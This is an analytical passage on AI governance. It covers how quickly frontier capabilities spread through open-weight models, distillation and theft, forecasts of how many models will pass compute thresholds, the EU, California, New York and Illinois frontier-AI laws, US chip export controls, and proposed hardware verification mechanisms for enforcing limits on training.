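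This fits both effects. Anyone with suitable hardware can soon run something as good as a recent frontier model, yet the leaders stay ahead. The lag depends on the subject and on how it is defined. In October 2026 Epoch put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score. By that measure, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, when it matched GPT-5.4, but the best closed model at the time scored well above both.

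But four months is shorter than the simple version of the model predicts. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026, against 150 for GPT-5 the previous August, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, an elevenfold saving should take 2.2 years, but Moonshot reached a similar score with that saving in less than six months.

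There are several possible explanations. Epoch's figure for GPT-5 is speculative, Moonshot may have had unusually good algorithms, and it may have learned from the outputs of other companies' models. Kimi K2.5 may also be better at tests than at ordinary work. We can't tell from the scores which of these matters most, but staying a few months behind is clearly much cheaper than leading. China's six leading AI companies, which include several of the main open-weight developers, earn only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

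The lag measures how soon an outsider can download a capability, not how soon they could train it. Only a handful of companies make the best open-weight models. If they stopped publishing them, everyone else's wait could grow from months to years, even though the cost of training had not changed.

### Ways around the cost of training

Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs only the hardware to run it. The largest models need several specialised chips, but smaller ones can run on a gaming computer. Epoch found in August 2025 that models of that size match the performance of frontier models within a year. So a capability may spread first to organisations with a server room and, some months later, to people at home.

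Copying a stronger model by distillation saves a developer part of the cost of making good training data and finding out what works. The developer still needs a model to start from, some compute, and people who know how to train it. The developer also needs continued access to the stronger model, which gives its owner a chance to notice the copying and refuse access. Distillation alone is unlikely to produce a model better than the one being copied.

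A thief could get the newest model with no lag. The cost of stealing it depends on how well its owner protects it, and hardly at all on the price of chips or the quality of algorithms, so it doesn't follow the rising cost of training frontier models or the falling cost of reproducing older capabilities. If a company has spent too little on security, a frontier model that cost billions to train might be cheaper to steal than last year's model is to reproduce.

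All of these routes start with a model that someone else trained. An actor can also train a weaker model and spend more on each run, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. The idea is older than language models. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue relied almost entirely on computing during the game, and examined over 100 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo used networks trained in advance to suggest moves and judge positions, so it could play the harder game of Go while examining far fewer positions.

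In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. This hundredfold difference is not a measurement, but it is useful for working out who would benefit.

Suppose the extra reasoning takes 10¹⁸ FLOP per answer. An actor that wants a million answers uses 10²⁴ FLOP for training and another 10²⁴ for running the model, a total of one fiftieth of 10²⁶. At about 100 million answers, the total reaches 10²⁶ and the saving is gone. A company with a popular chatbot would pass that number quickly, so it would use less compute overall by training a stronger model, whereas a group that needs only a few good answers would use less by training less and running the model more. Substitution therefore lowers the entry cost most for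 small, occasional users, the group that supporters of the second position worry about.

Making more attempts has limits. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of solving it at least once. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it needs about three million for the same chance. Someone also has to recognise the right answer. That is easy when the answer is a computer program that either works or doesn't, and much harder if each answer takes weeks to test in a laboratory.

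Hardware for running models is improving quickly too. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Any fixed rate for converting between training compute and running compute would therefore soon be out of date.

### How many can enter

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. They came from 12 developers in four countries: seven in the United States, three in China, one in France and one in Saudi Arabia. Epoch couldn't rule out that another 22 models had also reached that level. It has since given a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which would bring the number of developers to 13.

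Far fewer developers had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch was confident that xAI's Grok 3 had done so and less confident that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had. Grok 4 followed later. Only two developers, both American, were therefore known to have passed the threshold. The true number was probably higher even then, because Epoch had no figure for several OpenAI and Google models.

These lists count only entrants, and other actors could also enter. Microsoft had enough hardware to train a model on this scale, but none of the 33 models was its own. The lists also leave out developers that do well with less compute. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had a model on the list, and Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each took only about half of 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Both score far higher than GPT-4, which took several times as much compute.

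Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models up to 2028. They project the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year, and then divide it among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts are below, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
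| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold rises steeply, while the number near the frontier hardly changes. A rule would therefore apply to more models each year if its threshold stayed fixed, but not if the threshold moved with the frontier.

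Epoch's own 2025 projection is similar, with about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The number of models near the frontier is much less certain. In 2030 there could be 11 new models within a factor of ten of the largest, but three if only one or two developers keep investing, and 56 if AI proves lucrative and many do.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years from 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90% intervals. They consider this strong support, but they had also used data from those years to build the model, so the test shows that the model fits the past and is weaker evidence that it can predict the future. They also assume that more developers will train at the largest scale. If the largest run uses half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it uses 5%, there could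 be 20. Their forecast gives more weight to the smaller shares, so it can't be independent evidence that the number of developers at that scale will grow.

The forecasts count models, but an agreement has to bind developers and governments. In mid-2025, developers on Epoch's list averaged almost three models each. If that ratio held, 165 models would mean about 60 developers. If the same 12 developers made all of them, each would have about 14. Having 60 developers in 20 countries would seriously weaken the first position, but having the same 12 in four countries would not.

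To find out whether entry is becoming more or less expensive, someone would have to count, each year and by country, the developers whose training runs use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. A separate count would cover developers that come close to the leaders' performance with less compute. Companies would have to disclose their training compute, at least in confidence to a regulator. Tests that developers haven't seen in advance would show whether the followers are really four months behind.

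The cost of a fixed capability is harder to measure, because later developers rarely start from scratch. One way to measure it would be to pay a competent team each year to reproduce the same capability and record everything it spent, including on failed runs. A second team could do the same with access to the leaders' models. If the cost fell sixfold a year with that access and only threefold without it, governments would know how much of the fall they could hope to prevent by protecting those models.

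## AI: whom the rules reach and where they are enforced

Legislators have had to set thresholds without knowing how fast the price of a given AI capability is falling. The main laws regulate developers based on the compute they use for training, or on compute and revenue together. Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that dangerous models will take a lot of computing to train, and revenue tests add the assumption that their developers will also earn a lot of money.

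### Four laws and two thresholds

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on training compute to determine which general-purpose models face extra obligations. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It can contest the classification, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. The Commission may need that power, because DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 probably fell below the threshold.

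California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer", and those who also earned more than $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers" with more duties.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 |
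| California SB 53 | Publish a transparency report on new models and report critical incidents; large developers also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Enacted in 2026; audits begin in January 2028 |

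The states differ in details such as reporting deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The version that New York enacted in December 2025 allowed 72 hours.

New York has since softened its law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut the fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and replaced a test based on compute with California's revenue test. The old test covered developers that spent more than $100 million on compute, so it would have applied to a start-up with billions from investors but no sales. Under the new test, that start-up has only the basic duties.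 MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law.

A million-dollar fine is small for the companies these laws cover. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The satellite company Swarm had more to fear from losing future licences than from its fine, but none of the three state laws requires a licence to train a model. The EU's fines rise with turnover, so they threaten large companies more.

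The Illinois audits may matter more than the fines. Ansari found that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them. An auditor with access to a company's records could at least compare those figures with its computing bills. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first American law to require such audits. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million after the start date gets 90 days before the requirement applies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

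On paper, these laws reach well beyond the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means effectively every major frontier developer in the world. But it would be hard to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no American assets, and if the company had published its model for download, Illinois couldn't take back the copies.

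Congress could still override the states. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House helped stop a Utah bill with the same two thresholds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. Its first version would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November 2026 one of its two sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December.

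### Regulating companies instead of models

The state laws impose duties on companies that train a model above the threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing coverage on the company instead. Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI, regardless of which models it trains.

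They argue in part that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models by reasoning for longer before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Compute is also hard to define in a statute. Legislators have to decide, for example, whether to count failed training runs or the compute used to make artificial training data. If two states decide differently, the same model could exceed the threshold in only one of them.

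Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and insurers. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as firms because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the business can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one product at a time because a pill doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory.

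Falling chip prices also widen the reach of a FLOP threshold, but not of a dollar threshold. If chips keep getting 1.4 times cheaper a year, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP will cost a tenth as much in about seven years, and many more developers will be able to afford one. A threshold of a billion dollars will still cover only big spenders, though inflation will slowly lower it in real terms.

The obvious way to evade a spending test is to split a company into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that an attempt would be conspicuous because so few firms work at the frontier. The number of firms will stay small only while frontier work stays expensive, and the whole approach depends on that.

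Each test misses somebody. Here are five imaginary developers, all of which offer their models in Europe and the three states:

| Developer | EU: 10²⁵ FLOP | States, basic duties: 10²⁶ FLOP | States, full duties: also $500 million in revenue | Carnegie: $1 billion on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader: 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $10 billion in revenue, $8 billion on research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
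| Rich start-up: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue, $1.5 billion on research | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large company with many small models: 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at most, $50 billion in revenue, $2 billion on research | No | No | No | Yes |
| Efficient follower: 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $200 million in revenue, $300 million on research | No | No | No | No |
| Group adapting a downloaded model: almost no spending | No | No | No | No |

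The spending test works best for large developers, including those whose individual models are small. None of the tests would cover the efficient follower unless the European Commission designated its model, and such followers have been only months behind the leaders. The New York law excludes the group with a downloaded model by design. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company isn't a frontier developer if it only uses or hosts someone else's model, or builds applications on it.

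Legislators could also regulate users, but that would enormously increase the number of regulated entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a failed Texas bill as a warning. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They think a small firm might have had to write these plans and assessments before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Users also can't do much about a fault that arose in training, such as a model's tendency to deceive them.

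### Who makes the chips and who may buy them

A government can fine only developers it can reach, but it can deny chips to a developer abroad if it can reach the suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces links between about 9,700 organisations that build, finance, supply or use AI. Very few of them provide the hardware. Nvidia and AMD design chips, TSMC makes them with ASML's machines, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent them out. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips at or near the most advanced standards.

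The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later. The controls also cover chipmaking machines. In December 2025 the United States relaxed the controls and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

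If each of those chips had the computing capacity of one H100, the whole order would have given Chinese companies about half as much capacity as OpenAI has.

Policy tightened again in November 2026. On the 16th the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later it put Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, and six other South-East Asian firms on its list of restricted foreign companies. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips to China. Members of both parties in Congress want to write chip restrictions into the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

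Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. As for China's own production, an American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Both figures are old, and the official had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Ansari cites one researcher who thinks China is years or even decades from making everything it needs, and another who says Chinese chips are close to matching recent Western designs.

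Washington licensed the sale of 880,000 chips, which on rough figures is about six times the median estimate of a year's smuggling and more than four times Huawei's supposed output. The export control was at risk mainly because Washington itself had decided to allow sales. Emery-Xu and colleagues had predicted this kind of pressure from firms that want to export.

Enforcers also have to be willing to pursue the suppliers' customers. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues describe, Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. A supply chain with only a few companies is easier to monitor, but each company can afford good lobbyists.

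### What the hardware could enforce

Export controls are weakest after the sale, when a chip can move to another owner or country. Engineers have proposed using the hardware itself to keep track. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms, including some ordinary administrative ones, and rated how close each is to use. Some of them look like this:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, and their power to cut off customers; electricity monitoring; trade statistics; inspections in person; export controls |
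| Needs engineering but no new science | Identity checks on cloud customers; software that checks where a chip is; a register of chips |
| Needs research | Chips that securely count their own operations; cryptographic proof of what a training run did; off-switches inside chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only after several parties have signed for them |

One modest tool is the location check, in which trusted servers exchange messages with a chip and time the replies. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Researchers whom Ansari cites think a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years. Nvidia now says it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

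Secure counting would be much more useful for a treaty, because it could show whether a training run had stayed below a limit, but it is much further off. The review's estimate is 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough of the world's chips have it. A programme that began today would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034.

If the cost of a fixed capability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall about 420-fold in five and a half years and about 6,500-fold in eight. The new chips could still help to supervise the leaders, who will need huge numbers of them, but they would come too late to keep anything that is dangerous today out of other people's hands.

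Ansari argues that a treaty between states may not need tamper-proof hardware if tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find later, as with nuclear safeguards. That seems reasonable if the other side still has time to respond, but not for a danger where the first breach is fatal. Off-switches also raise a political problem, because a country that buys chips is unlikely to welcome a switch that lets a foreign government turn off its data centres.

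MIRI's draft treaty would rely mostly on tools in the top row, so two governments that wanted such a treaty could start without waiting for new chips.

### Who has been at the table

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

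Five of the most important developers and the main designer of their chips signed the accord, so it covers much of the frontier. But the Chinese, French and Saudi developers that had trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP did not sign, and neither did Microsoft, which has the hardware to train a frontier model.

Governments have discussed AI in large groups, such as the 28 countries and the European Union that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, but the dialogue announced in September 2026 includes only the United States and China. Their officials discussed AI during trade negotiations that month, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Days later, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree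 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would be held by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Trump also said in Shenzhen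 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

None of this limits what anyone may train. An incident channel can still be useful with only two members, since each mainly needs to know that the other's accident isn't an attack. The promise about military decisions would be hard to check for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. An observer can't tell from outside whether a person or a program chose a target.

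A treaty that controlled the supply of chips would also need the cooperation of governments outside the US-China dialogue. Taiwan makes most of the chips, the Netherlands is home to ASML, and Japan has an important part of the supply chain. The United States has leverage over all three, but it would have to rely on them to turn away customers for years.

### Whether chips are like uranium

Critics of these plans doubt that controlling chips can work for AI as controlling uranium did for nuclear weapons. The article in AI Frontiers calls the nuclear regime an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere, but the authors expect Chinese companies to learn to make what they now have to import. They add that if open-weight models are good enough for most businesses, armies and criminals, many buyers won't need large stocks of the best chips.

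The article also argues that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. It gives this as a reason to drop the comparison, but the difference partly supports controlling chips. A uranium embargo that leaks enough for one bomb has largely failed. If a chip embargo leaks 140,000 chips, the buyers have about 8% of OpenAI's capacity, assuming each chip equals an H100, and are still well behind in anything that depends on scale. The leak matters far more if the danger comes from a particular capability that 140,000 chips are enough to reach.

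*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026) makes the fullest case that verification is the real obstacle. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, ranks technologies by how easily an outsider can detect dangerous work. Nuclear weapons are the easiest to detect because they need large plants and special materials. Biological weapons are harder, though sellers can screen DNA orders and a country might reveal a planned attack by vaccinating its own people first. AI is the hardest. In his example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented chips looks just like forecasting the weather.

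The example is weaker than it first appears, because a typical model of that size would fall below the thresholds in all four laws. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. A run 80 times as large, like the one for Grok 4, needs a site that is much harder to mistake for anything else.

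Cloud companies may also be able to tell AI training from weather forecasting. Ansari cites software that recognised training runs with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That test took place under cooperative conditions, and even at 95% accuracy most alarms can be false if training runs are rare. Suppose one job in 100 is a training run and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. Out of 10,000 jobs, it will correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six is real. An inspector could handle that share of false alarms after excluding every job too small to matter, but probably not if small jobs mattered too.

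Koonin makes two other objections that better detection wouldn't answer. States keep agreements when they give up little by complying, and he expects AI to be too valuable for restraint to last. He also thinks voters won't give up better medicine and higher productivity for long. Both objections are about demand, as were the explanations for why so few states wanted the bomb, but here they suggest there will be more entrants.

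His warning that a company could escape supervision by moving abroad is less convincing. A frontier developer can move its staff, but it would find it harder to move data centres that cost $10 billion or to keep the right to buy American chips. The state laws would still apply if it wanted American customers. A small developer could leave much more easily.

One reply to the critics is to inspect people and documents as well as machines. AI Frontiers has also published an article arguing that an AI slowdown needn't wait for futuristic technology that makes cheating impossible, because the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Such access would answer much of Koonin's worry about telling one use of a data centre from another. It would also expose each country's best methods to people its rival trusts, which Vaynman and Volpe think states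 will refuse to allow.

Koonin supports some rules. He would require American developers to keep records of their models' abilities and failures for a government body to see, and he would seek international agreements on narrow subjects, such as AI that designs biological weapons. He also wants more spending on defence and continued American leadership. The AI Frontiers article proposes using existing bodies that regulate particular industries. Both proposals take the spread of capable models as given, and neither does much to address the fear that a leading developer will lose control of its own system.

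### Five developers, fifty or five thousand

How much enforcement can achieve depends heavily on how many developers could train a model dangerous enough to regulate. Suppose each of them needs ten full-time inspectors and the danger is such that one serious breach is enough for disaster:

| Capable developers | Inspectors | Chance that all comply if each is 95% reliable | Reliability each needs for a 90% chance that all comply |
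|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 77% | 97.9% |
| 50 | 500 | 8% | 99.8% |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | Practically zero | 99.998% |

If AI had only five developers, inspectors could work inside each company and follow a training run from its first week. Legislators would hardly need a threshold, since everyone would know which companies they meant. If all five were American or Chinese, an agreement would need only those two governments. Chip controls would help keep the number at five. The main weakness would be that each company was important enough for its own government to protect, as the US government has reason to protect SpaceX.

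Fifty developers would probably be spread over many countries. In mid-2025, countries with any developers had about three each on average, a ratio that would put 50 developers under about 17 governments. Each government could supervise its own companies, as states do with private satellites, but the most lenient one would then set the effective standard. Yearly audits like those in Illinois would be more realistic than resident inspectors. Cloud companies and chip suppliers could report their largest customers to help regulators find developers that hadn't come forward. Legislators would also have to decide whether to raise the compute threshold until only the leading developers were above it, or keep it and hire more staff.

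A single country could plausibly supervise five thousand developers, since American regulators oversee more than 4,000 banks. But as Koonin notes, a bank depends on its charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. A developer that rents chips from a licensed cloud company is similarly dependent, because the company can cut it off. A developer that owns its chips, or is based in a country that doesn't cooperate, doesn't depend on a licensed company in this way. The last column of the table also shows why no inspectorate could promise to prevent every breach.

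Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous models become that common. Strict rules on who may possess or use a model would threaten personal liberty, and the two doubt that such rules would work for long without close cooperation between governments. They would spend heavily on protecting power grids, hospitals and other essential systems from attack, with help from the leaders' newer models. To guard against biological weapons, governments could screen DNA orders, which Koonin also favours. Most of the enforcement would then fall on laboratory suppliers, the owners of vulnerable systems and the police.

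A government may face all three situations at once. Five companies might be able to train the newest system, while 50 could train one a year older and 5,000 could adapt a downloaded model. The government would still want inspectors inside the leading companies, because new dangers would probably appear there before anyone had prepared a defence. How many inspectors it needed for the companies behind them would depend on whether last year's models were already dangerous.
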